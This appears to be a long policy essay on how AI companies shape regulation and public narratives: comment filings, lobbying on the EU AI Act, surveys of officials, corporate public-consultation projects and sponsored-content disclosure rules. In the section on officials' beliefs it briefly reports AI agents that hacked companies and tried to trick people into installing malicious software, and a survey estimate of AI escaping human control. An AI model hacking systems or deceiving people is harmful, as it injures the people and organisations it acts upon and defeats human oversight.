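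Companies that call for "evidence-based" policy put rather little published evidence in their own submissions. Their trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the detailed legal argument to the associations. Citing one's own work was common in every group, but 38 organisations, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of it.

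Counting citations may miss the industry's main advantage, which is that a company can tell a regulator what happened when it tested an unreleased model, even though there is no published source to cite. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Such officials might give more weight to one unpublished test result than to 20 citations. Tran and colleagues also left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so their study covers organised interests much better than it covers the public.

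The study also does not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a final rule. Research on other subjects gives mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A rule's explanatory notes may therefore cite a company whose comment did not affect what the rule requires. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

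### Counting capture in the news

Officials also read newspapers, where the people who explain AI often work for companies. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of The New York Times which found that 67 percent of quotations about AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. The newspaper tended to describe industry insiders as "experts" and civil society representatives as "sceptics". Readers could easily conclude that only the insiders understood the subject. But some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought parts of the press were strongly hostile to technology companies, and a journalist may quote an executive to criticise the company.

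Birhane and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to map the industry's influence on AI policy. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate; market influence, such as setting technical standards; breaking or evading the law; and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by breaking or evading the law.

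In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found narratives that they thought served to justify capture. The most frequent was "regulation stifles innovation", followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race.

Of the 100 articles, the team drew 25 at random from a collection its own researchers had built by sharing articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The results differ greatly between the two sets.

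| Found in | All 100 articles | The team's 25 | Reuters' 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the team's articles and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Articles that people save because they concern capture will contain more of it, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news. The most common narrative appeared in about ten of the 75 Reuters reports. However, Reuters is a single agency with a restrained style, and opinion pages may contain far more of these narratives.

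The researchers also often disagreed. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on some for 44 and agreed on none for 35. Exact agreement is hard with 27 labels to choose from, so the 35 articles with no overlap matter more than the low number of exact matches. The readers then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. For example, one reader had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, and the team removed the label. This process corrected mistakes, but another team could follow the same instructions and arrive at a total well above or below 249.

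Some of the labels also cover conduct that requires no influence over officials. For example, a company can break copyright law without having captured the copyright office, and a report that a regulator is pursuing the company may be evidence that the law is working.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or determine its causes. Their stronger conclusion, that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, therefore depends on a judgement about how these mechanisms affect laws, which the count does not test. The study is most useful as a list of mechanisms to look for.

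The study's funding deserves the same scrutiny as corporate funding. Birhane's laboratory receives some of its funding from the European AI & Society Fund, which also pays campaigners to promote other accounts of AI. The fund's *Shaping the AI debate* lists the belief that regulation stifles innovation among the obstacles facing the groups it supports. The laboratory disclosed this funding, so readers can take it into account.

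### Can an honest argument be capture?

An official who worries that regulation stifles innovation may have done so long before meeting anyone from an AI company. Experts named innovation as one of the goals when Wei and colleagues asked them what AI regulation should achieve. A lobbyist who says that regulation stifles innovation may also believe it, and may be right about a particular rule. Drug approval has shown how a rule can hold back small innovators. Dickinson fears that AI laws would entrench the leading firms, and thinks the danger is greater in AI because regulators know less than the companies do and a few companies control most of the resources.

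The general claim that regulation harms innovation is almost impossible to test because it leaves out which rule, whose innovation and how much harm. In an invented example, a company tells a parliamentary committee that compulsory audits would cost a typical start-up €400,000 a year. The committee could check this by asking auditors for their prices. If the figure is about right and the committee exempts very small firms, the company's warning has improved the law. But if the true cost is €40,000 and the committee abandons the audits without checking, the company has got its way with a wrong figure.

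A company's use of the slogan should therefore not count as capture by itself, because then no company could use it to object to a bad rule without being accused of capture. Birhane and colleagues have better grounds for suspicion in the eight articles where they found both the competitiveness narrative and a government that repeated the industry's position while giving little weight to others. Even in those cases, officials may have held the view first, as in the study of trade agreements, where lobbyists built on what officials already believed.

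### From a company's paper to the AI Act

The negotiations over the AI Act are an unusually well-documented case. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about the draft law. Time magazine obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and reported on it in June 2023. OpenAI objected to a proposed amendment that would have treated an AI system as high-risk, and so subject to strict duties, if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. It argued that a separate duty to label such content and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine would be enough.

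The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment but kept a duty of transparency. The documents show that OpenAI asked for the change, that officials received the request, and that the approved text matched it on this point.

OpenAI's paper may not have caused officials to drop the amendment. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. The amendment was so broad that it might have covered a program that drafts emails, and an official could have decided to drop it for that reason without ever hearing from OpenAI. The Parliament also added new duties for companies that build large general models, so OpenAI did not escape regulation.

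It is also unclear whether any influence came from persuading officials or from the prospect of OpenAI leaving Europe. OpenAI's paper gave reasons that an official may have found convincing. But in May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Drafting records could help settle this if they showed who proposed removing the amendment, when, and on what grounds. To show regulatory capture, a critic would also have to explain why the public was worse off with labels than with the stricter duties.

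A phrase shared by officials and companies is usually weaker evidence of industry influence than a shared provision. Birhane and colleagues observe that officials' talk of "simplification" and "cutting red tape" tends to come before open calls for deregulation. Their web summary gives the example of Ursula von der Leyen, who called for simplification before explicitly advocating deregulation in October 2025. Companies had asked for simplification too, but European officials were promising to simplify their rules decades before ChatGPT, so she could have used the word without a lobbyist suggesting it. Officials are much less likely to arrive independently at a narrow request, such as removing one particular amendment.

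Critics of the industry have also got their ideas into official documents. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of American federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics had been remarkably successful in drawing attention to social and ethical questions. Their success was partial, because the government added these concerns to a strategy still centred on economic and geopolitical goals.

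### An experiment on legislators

Documents can show what officials received, but an experiment can better show whether a message affected them. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment that Schiff and Schiff ran with an AI think tank in late 2021. They emailed about 7,300 American state legislators and varied the message at random. Some legislators received a story, for instance about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received factual information about AI, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Every email included an invitation to an online seminar.

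Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage with the email than those in the control group, and factual information produced about the same increase. Stories about social harm worked as well as those about economic and international competition, regardless of the legislator's party. This gives lobbyists less reason to rely on framing AI as a race, and critics less reason to think that framing is irresistible.

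Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and seminar registrations, which are signs of interest, not belief. A legislator may open a story about China and disagree with all of it. The peer-reviewed article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, describes the recipients as legislative offices, so aides may have made some of the clicks. The 30 percent increase in engagement is relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices would have engaged anyway, 13 would have done so after receiving a story.

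The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators had a position on AI. Soon afterwards, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Early AI bills often won support from both parties, partly because neither had made AI its own issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Bipartisan support became harder to win as lobbying grew more coordinated and AI became attached to issues that already divided the parties. A message that could have shaped a legislator's first impression in 2021 may now have to overcome their party's position. However, only about 2 percent of the legislators invited to the survey took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

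### What officials say they believe

The available surveys mostly find policymakers concerned about AI and willing to regulate it, which suggests that the industry's reassurances have not persuaded most of them.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Public concern also jumped over roughly the same period, so the officials may have been reacting to ChatGPT and the news about it, like everyone else.

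Fifty-two percent of these officials said they were not adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to face such decisions within a few years. People who feel uninformed may be easier to persuade, as the newcomers at the Harvard talk seemed to be. But local officials have little say over the most advanced models, and these answers are more than three years old.

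A newer survey covers people closer to national decisions. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87 percent of whom worked or had worked for the government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

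The estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within a decade, but a median of one in three does not support that. The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Nearly all the respondents had already worked on AI policy, so they are not typical of officials.

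These surveys don't show who or what persuaded the officials. Their worries could come from safety groups, company leaders' own warnings, classified briefings or using the products. Events may matter more than any of these. On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly. They pointed to recent reports of AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this "a warning shot to us all". The incidents gave the sponsors, who already supported regulation, a stronger argument to use with colleagues.

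The national security survey closed before most of those reports appeared. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its respondents already feared that relying so heavily on companies for knowledge of AI leaves the government open to regulatory capture, and said the government has no reliable way to test the most advanced models itself. An official who distrusts everything a company says about safety may still have to use the company's figures to make decisions.

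## How can public engagement be told from narrative capture?

How a company ran a project is a better basis for a test than its intentions. An official who depends on the company's figures, or someone watching a film it paid for, can often find out how it ran the project but cannot know what it intended. Public engagement is communication or consultation that helps people form their own view and leaves room for conclusions the sponsor dislikes. Narrative capture requires that the sponsor's account has become the default and that the audience cannot readily see or correct the sponsor's influence. Seven questions help to judge what the audience can see and correct.

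| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can the audience see who paid? | The sponsor's name is in the film, post or survey | The name is only in a press release or an official filing |
| Who sets the question? | Participants can widen the subject | The sponsor has worded it so that some answers cannot come up |
| Who can veto the content? | A contract gives the creators the final say | The sponsor approves scripts, guests or findings |
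| Do unwelcome results come out? | Outsiders hold the data and may publish them | The sponsor picks which findings to release |
| Does the message match what the sponsor knows? | Public claims agree with internal tests | The public version leaves out internal doubts |
| Can critics reach the same audience? | Critics take part, or have time and means to reply | The message arrives too late or too often for a reply |
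| Does the outcome bind the sponsor? | The sponsor said beforehand what it would do with the result | The sponsor can ignore the result without explanation |

A film could do badly on all seven and still not capture anyone because it had no audience, so anyone who alleges capture must also show that the sponsor's account has become the default one.

### Where the questions come from

The questions about money, control and publication come from research ethics. The Belmont Report, which an American government commission issued in 1979 after scandals in medical research, holds that people can consent to a study only if they have the relevant information, understand it and take part voluntarily. Most people would consider the sponsor's identity relevant. In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish a study whose sponsor had sole control of the data or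 could block publication. They later required researchers to register clinical trials in advance, so that companies could not hide the ones that went badly. These rules suit a survey or a consultation better than a film, because screenwriters have no duty to be balanced.

Research on science communication explains why it matters who sets the question. Experts often assume that people distrust a technology because they lack facts, a view critics call the deficit model. The sociologist Brian Wynne found a different problem among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster landed on their hills in 1986. Officials first expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last three weeks, but they lasted for years. Government scientists had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay, but the hill farms stood on acid, peaty soil. The official advice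 also made little use of the farmers' extensive knowledge of their land and how sheep grazed on it, so explaining the advice more clearly would not have solved the problem.

*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) describes an informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata. The researchers expected the teachers to object that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western, and asked about a sentence featuring a fox. The teachers did not mind the fox, but one worried that if schools across India used the same chatbot, students would learn to predict the quiz. The researchers could not have learned this from a survey that asked only about cultural bias.

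Theories of participation are mostly about power. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on housing, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which describes a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to change participants' minds while appearing to consult them. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Citizens gain real power on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

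The ladder helps show whether a consultation binds its sponsor, but it is a poor guide to much else. Few people would want randomly chosen citizens to design the filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen. An honest documentary gives its viewers no power, yet it is not manipulation. Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer later distinguished communication, which gives the public information, from consultation, which collects information from the public, and participation, in which information goes both ways. A sponsor that only wants to tell people something has not promised them influence, so whether the outcome binds the sponsor matters mainly when it asks for their views.

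### One film fund, changed a feature at a time

Suppose an AI company gives $5 million to a fund for ten short films. The company's name is in the opening titles, an independent jury chooses proposals on any theme, and the directors have the final say over their films. One film is about a company that loses control of its AI, and it screens with the others. This is public engagement, even though the company gains some goodwill from it.

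If the company removes its name from the films and changes nothing else, no film becomes less honest. But someone who sees several of them may conclude that young directors have independently become interested in AI, and has no reason to ask who selected those directors. Google came close to this with the horror film *Cuckoo*, where its contribution was credited only to "100 Zeros".

The company could instead put its name on the films but require approval of the scripts. If the jury chooses ten and the company rejects the three darkest, viewers of the other seven know who paid and can be suitably sceptical, but they cannot see what was rejected. How bad this is depends on what the company says about the fund. If it calls the films its own, they are long adverts. If it presents them as the free work of independent artists, it is misleading people even though its name is on every film.

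In the last version the directors regain the final say, the company's name stays, and the company releases the films a week before a town votes on its new data centre. One film, about a town that a data centre saved, is unchanged from the first version. But opponents will struggle to answer it within a week, and its effect is probably strongest soon after people see it. If the company released it a month after the vote, the timing would hardly matter.

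The changes also reinforce one another. Script approval does more damage when viewers don't know there is a sponsor, because they have no reason to wonder what it removed. Hidden sponsorship also makes late release more damaging, since a journalist may need months to find out who paid.

### Why no single feature is enough

Each of the seven features can mislead on its own. Mobil put its name on newspaper advertorials about climate change but told readers only part of what its own managers had heard. An employee who leaks a document anonymously hides the source but may be telling the truth. A company could promise to obey the result of a public vote after making sure every option on the ballot suited it.

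Adding up a score doesn't work either. A soap advert would score badly, because the manufacturer chooses the subject, approves every word, publishes no unwelcome results and promises the audience nothing, but nobody is captured. A company that knowingly lies about a safety test could still score well on the other six questions.

A public claim that contradicts what the sponsor knows is enough to establish deception. The other features are best judged together and against what the project claims to be. The most worrying combination is a sponsor that controls the content and hides its involvement. If the sponsor controls the content but fully discloses its role, the project is advertising. A consultation that changes nothing is a minor fault if the company called it a survey, but a serious one if the company presented it as a democratic process.

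### Meta's Community Forums

Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, reviewed work based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. *Going public* (2023) found very little research on public participation in commercial AI laboratories, and warned of "participation washing", the use of consultation for show.

Meta has the longest-running programme. It recruits and surveys a representative sample in each country. Participants then study briefing materials, talk in AI-moderated groups of eight to ten, question a panel of experts and answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs the process with Meta and publishes the final report.

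| Forum | Participants | Countries | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How should AI agents provide proactive, personalised experiences? |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How should AI agents be used? |

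The 2024 question is worded as if AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) should be proactive and personalised, and as if any objection to this were beside the point. A participant could still object during the discussion. None of the questions is about whether companies should build more powerful systems, or what should happen if they lose control of one.

Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that majorities at the 2023 forum thought AI had a positive impact, and that more people did after deliberating. Fair education and effective advertising could both produce that result, so it matters who wrote the briefing materials. Meta develops them with Stanford and outside experts. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, civil society groups and academics checked the materials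 for balance for the 2025 forum, which Meta held with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with notices that tell users about AI activity, a more neutral default style for AI agents, and the company's approach to what chatbots remember. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as users know. That conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to personalise its products. It may also be what participants thought, and others can check this against the published results. But Meta does not list any proposal that participants supported and it rejected, so its account is little help in judging how much their views influenced decisions when they conflicted with its plans.

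The 2025 participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance, unless users had safeguards such as final approval. Four months later, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* listed these findings but no resulting change to a product or policy. That is a short time, and Meta says such changes can take longer.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

In 2023 OpenAI paid ten outside teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One team held small-group video discussions with an AI moderator. Another built a platform that let African artists earn money when their designs helped train an image generator.

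Moats and Ganguly interviewed or corresponded with representatives of about half the teams, who said OpenAI did not try to steer them after awarding the money. This counts strongly in the programme's favour. But OpenAI had already steered the work through its call for proposals, which required methods that could scale up and tests with at least 500 people. One team said OpenAI preferred results in the form of principles for an AI to follow. Most teams therefore asked people how a chatbot should behave rather than what worried them about AI.

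OpenAI published at least one awkward lesson, that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, which could skew the results. It also said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX argued that a process with nothing at stake is "market research". Many of the teams thought OpenAI was not very interested in their findings, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

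OpenAI did set up a team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it published the results of a consultation on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that their rankings agreed with the Model Spec about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. But participants never commented on the document itself. OpenAI chose the prompts, and one of its models judged which answers the document favoured, so the 80 percent figure depends on how that model interpreted the document.

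After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with participants, and that its most fundamental rules were the least likely to change. It also released the data. The public therefore had some influence over how a chatbot talks, on terms that the company set.

### Anthropic's public constitution

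In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on principles for a public alternative to the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They could see that "a team of AI researchers" was running the exercise, but it is unclear whether they saw Anthropic's name.

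The organisers made many choices that affected the outcome. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. They supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because a list of principles could not give the model a way to report anything. That decision was technically reasonable, but it also removed a question about what AI companies should do when they see evidence of a crime.

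To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers divided participants into two groups with different opinions and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. If 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, which was above the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 99 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other would score 0.59 and fail, even if the first group made up four fifths of the participants and 91 percent of everyone agreed. The method protects a minority from having principles forced on it, but it also drops popular principles that a minority dislikes.

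The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues published the data and the code, including results unfavorable to the company's own constitution.

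Anthropic then used very little of it. In its *Model Card Claude 3* (2024), the company said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the whole document with a 79-page constitution that, according to Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), neither refers to the experiment nor incorporates its lessons. The missing reference is easy to verify, but the second claim is harder to establish, since the constitution could share many of the public's principles without crediting them. Abiri, a law professor who has proposed his own scheme for public involvement, rejects the defence that somebody has to decide and that Anthropic at least does so thoughtfully. He argues that this defence confuses transparency with legitimacy, because publishing the rules tells people what a company decided but does not mean they authorised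 it to decide.

Anthropic has since consulted far more people. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke to Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. Some respondents complained about lost jobs or feared machines smarter than humans. But all of them already used Claude, so the interviews are a poor way to learn what non-users think. In the Annenberg surveys, frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than people who did not use it.

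### What an independent panel can ask

In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI. Ibison recounts that its members attended events around a conference on AI, questioned experts and tried the tools themselves. They then wrote recommendations for government, academia, civil society and industry.

A company's forum can usually advise the company on how to adjust a product. Because this panel was independent, it could advise a government to restrain the company. Its recommendations were not binding, however, so its participants had no more power than those in Meta's forums, and it ranked no higher on Arnstein's ladder.

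Independence from industry is also a matter of degree. In October 2025 the Stanford laboratory that works with Meta held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law. The organisers compared the results with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. The law concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, not the most advanced models. Still, the laboratory can evidently ask the public about regulation when somebody requests it, so the narrow questions in Meta's forums reflect what Meta wanted to know rather than a limit of the method.

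Narrow questions are also common outside the large companies. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects. Only ten let the people affected help decide what the AI was for, and only three involved them throughout. *Constraining Participation* (2024) concludes that the exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic may change how the companies make decisions about their models but do not significantly change who holds power.

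### The test applied

In the table, "unknown" means that the public record does not settle the answer, and it should not count as a pass.

| Case | Payer visible? | Who sets the question? | Who can veto? | Unwelcome results come out? | Matches private knowledge? | Critics reach the audience? | Binds the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums | Yes, in the reports | Meta, later with other firms | Unknown | Yes, through Stanford | Unknown | Partly, as reviewers and panellists in 2025 | No |
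| OpenAI's grants | Yes, in the reports | OpenAI, then the teams | The teams, by their account | Yes, some | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Readers yes, participants unclear | The organisers; participants added statements | The organisers | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| People's Panel on AI | Organiser yes, funders unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
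| Future Vision XPRIZE | Yes | Organisers, who required hope | Screeners and judges; the feature unknown | Unlikely, given the rules | Unknown | Not through the prize | Only to pay the winners |
| TBPN | Yes, except perhaps in clips | The presenters, OpenAI says | The presenters, OpenAI says | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By contract; enforcement unknown |
| Undisclosed influencers | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, in replies | Unknown |
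| *AI 2027* | Authors yes, donors unclear | The authors | The authors; donors' role unknown | Yes, in revised forecasts | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Philanthropic risk campaigns | Often | The campaign groups | Some groups say donors cannot | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |

The influencers with undisclosed sponsors come closest to meeting the conditions for capture. Their followers could not tell they were sponsored, and even investigators could not identify most of the clients. The Future Vision XPRIZE is openly promotional, since every entry had to offer a hopeful vision. The company consultations are a limited form of public engagement. They produced some results the companies might not have wanted, but the companies chose the subject and kept control of every decision.

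TBPN, OpenAI's talk show, is impossible to classify yet, because its answers consist largely of OpenAI's own assurances.

*AI 2027* and the philanthropic campaigns do not count as public engagement simply because their authors oppose the industry. The *AI 2027* team publishes revisions when its forecasts change, which is a good sign, but it chose a frightening plot as freely as the XPRIZE organisers chose a hopeful one. *Slaughterbots*, the Future of Life Institute's film about killer drones, was also promotion. A safety group that used polling to choose its subject would be closer to narrative capture, since its message would no longer match its own reasons.

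Every entry in the private knowledge column is unknown, although a mismatch between private knowledge and public statements would be the most serious finding. Lawsuits and archives eventually revealed what tobacco and oil companies knew, and METR provided the equivalent information for Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research.

### Objections

A test for narrative capture does not need to separate sincere sponsors from cynical ones, so it can withstand the most basic complaint, that motives are hidden. A sincere optimist can run a fund that excludes every dark story, while a cynical company can run a fair consultation because its contract with a university requires it. Here the cynical company serves the audience better. What a sponsor knew is harder to observe than who approved a script, but a document can still settle it.

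Others point out that every funder has interests, including charities, universities and governments. A ministry that has already promised to attract AI investment, for example, may want a citizens' panel that agrees. Having an interest therefore shouldn't be treated as a failing, and none of the seven questions treats it as one. But funding shouldn't all be treated alike, because some funders have more control over results than others. A foundation that hands over its money and cannot block publication has less influence over a result than one that approves the draft, whatever either wants.

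The test could silence the firms that know the most. Only the companies have seen their unreleased models, and the public would lose a great deal if people dismissed everything they said. The test helps people decide how closely to check a message, and a company can do badly on it and still be right. But careless use of the test would penalise companies for being open. Researchers can criticise Anthropic for ignoring the public's constitution only because Anthropic published the comparison. If critics counted only the failings they could see, a company that consulted nobody and released nothing would get the best result, so missing information must not count as a pass.

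The hardest objection is that an honest, fully labelled message can still dominate by volume. Suppose a company runs 50 signed adverts for every reply its critics can afford. Each advert is acceptable on its own, but repetition makes claims more believable. The only answer is to judge the campaign as a whole, including whether critics can reach the same audience. Nobody has established a ratio at which spending becomes capture, and any such ratio probably varies with how much people already know. Heavy advertising can also fail, as the November votes against data centres suggest.

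"Narrative capture" may be a way of insulting people who disagree. A critic could call any popular opinion captured and treat the public's denials as further proof. The charge therefore needs evidence that a critic could look for and fail to find. The critic must first show that the account is a group's default, meaning that most members state it without giving a reason or source and that all the options they discuss assume it. The critic must then trace the account to the sponsor and show that independent evidence does not explain its spread.

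Reassurance about AI fails this check among the American public, since more people are concerned than excited. The idea of a race with China is a better candidate for capture among federal officials, but many of them worried about China before any AI company encouraged them to. Stronger evidence would be a government strategy whose options all assumed that superintelligence was coming and didn't include slowing it down, along with early drafts showing that officials took the assumption from OpenAI's policy paper without examining it.

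## Which safeguards have worked, and would they work for AI?

Sponsors can abandon voluntary safeguards whenever they like, so governments have tried to make sponsors in other industries identify themselves, stay out of some media or give up control of the research they fund. Disclosure rules are the most common because they are inexpensive and don't stop anyone from speaking.

### Labels on paid posts

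The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement broadly, as any promotional message that people are likely to think reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must disclose any connection with the seller that could change how much weight people give the message, unless the audience already expects that connection. Online, the disclosure must be "unavoidable", so a note on an influencer's profile page is not enough. Advertisers, influencers and marketing agencies can all be liable.

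The guides define a product to include a company or a whole industry, so they might apply to a paid post that praises American AI without mentioning a chatbot. They also require enough information for people to judge how much the connection between endorser and sponsor matters. For a vitamin pill, the word "ad" is usually enough, because anyone can guess who paid for the praise. Melissa Strahle called for investment in American-made AI in a post labelled as an advert, but her followers could not guess from the label who had paid for it.

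A sponsor could reply that such a post is political opinion and outside the commission's authority. The guides do not settle this, since their examples concern things like dog food and laser eye surgery. The guides also exclude obviously fictional dramatisations, so they probably do not cover films such as *Sweetwater*.

The guides are stricter about research. A company that cites a study in an advert must disclose that it paid for the study, even if outside researchers ran it. In one example, a drug company tells a dermatologist that a treatment works but withholds a larger, better study that found no significant benefit, and the company is liable for the resulting claim. An AI company that advertised a good safety result and withheld a worse one might also be liable, though the rule would not obviously cover a policy paper.

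### Do people notice, and does it matter?

*A literature review of the effects of disclosing sponsored content*, which covers 21 studies, found that awareness of disclosure labels is rather low, but that people who notice one recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them. A meta-analysis of 61 papers by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues found that disclosure made people more resistant to a message and lowered their opinion of its source and of the brand.

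Labels have limited benefit when few viewers notice them. In a hypothetical campaign where three in ten viewers notice a label and it halves the message's effect on them, the campaign loses only 15 percent of its total effect.

Labels seem to matter most when the speaker looks independent. In *This Post Is Sponsored* (2017), an experiment with Facebook posts, the word "Sponsored" helped people recognise a post as advertising only when a celebrity had shared it. People presumably already knew that a brand's own posts were advertising. Labels should therefore make more difference for influencers whose sponsorship would otherwise be undisclosed than for Meta's signed adverts for data centres.

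Disclosure can also increase trust. Sunita Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson reported in 2018 that people who read a blog post without much thought trusted the blogger more if the post disclosed a conflict of interest, apparently because they took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. Readers who thought about the disclosure trusted the blogger less. In an earlier experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

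Evidence on disclosing political donors is more encouraging. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advert from an unfamiliar group, and those who also learned who funded the group were more supportive of the candidate it attacked. Unlike the word "sponsored" alone, a donor's name gives voters something to reason about.

### Europe's rules and the platforms' exit

The European Union has gone further with a regulation on political advertising that covers paid messages designed to influence laws or regulations, as well as those about elections. It would probably cover a campaign like Meta's about farming towns if the campaign ran in Brussels while officials were drafting rules for data centres. Editorial content is exempt unless a third party pays for it, so the regulation might not cover a talk show owned by an AI company.

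Calabrese (2026) explains in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* that the label must name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, identify the election or law at stake, and disclose any use of targeting. The label must also stay attached when other people share the advert. That would deal with a weakness of American disclosures, which often disappear when someone reposts a short clip.

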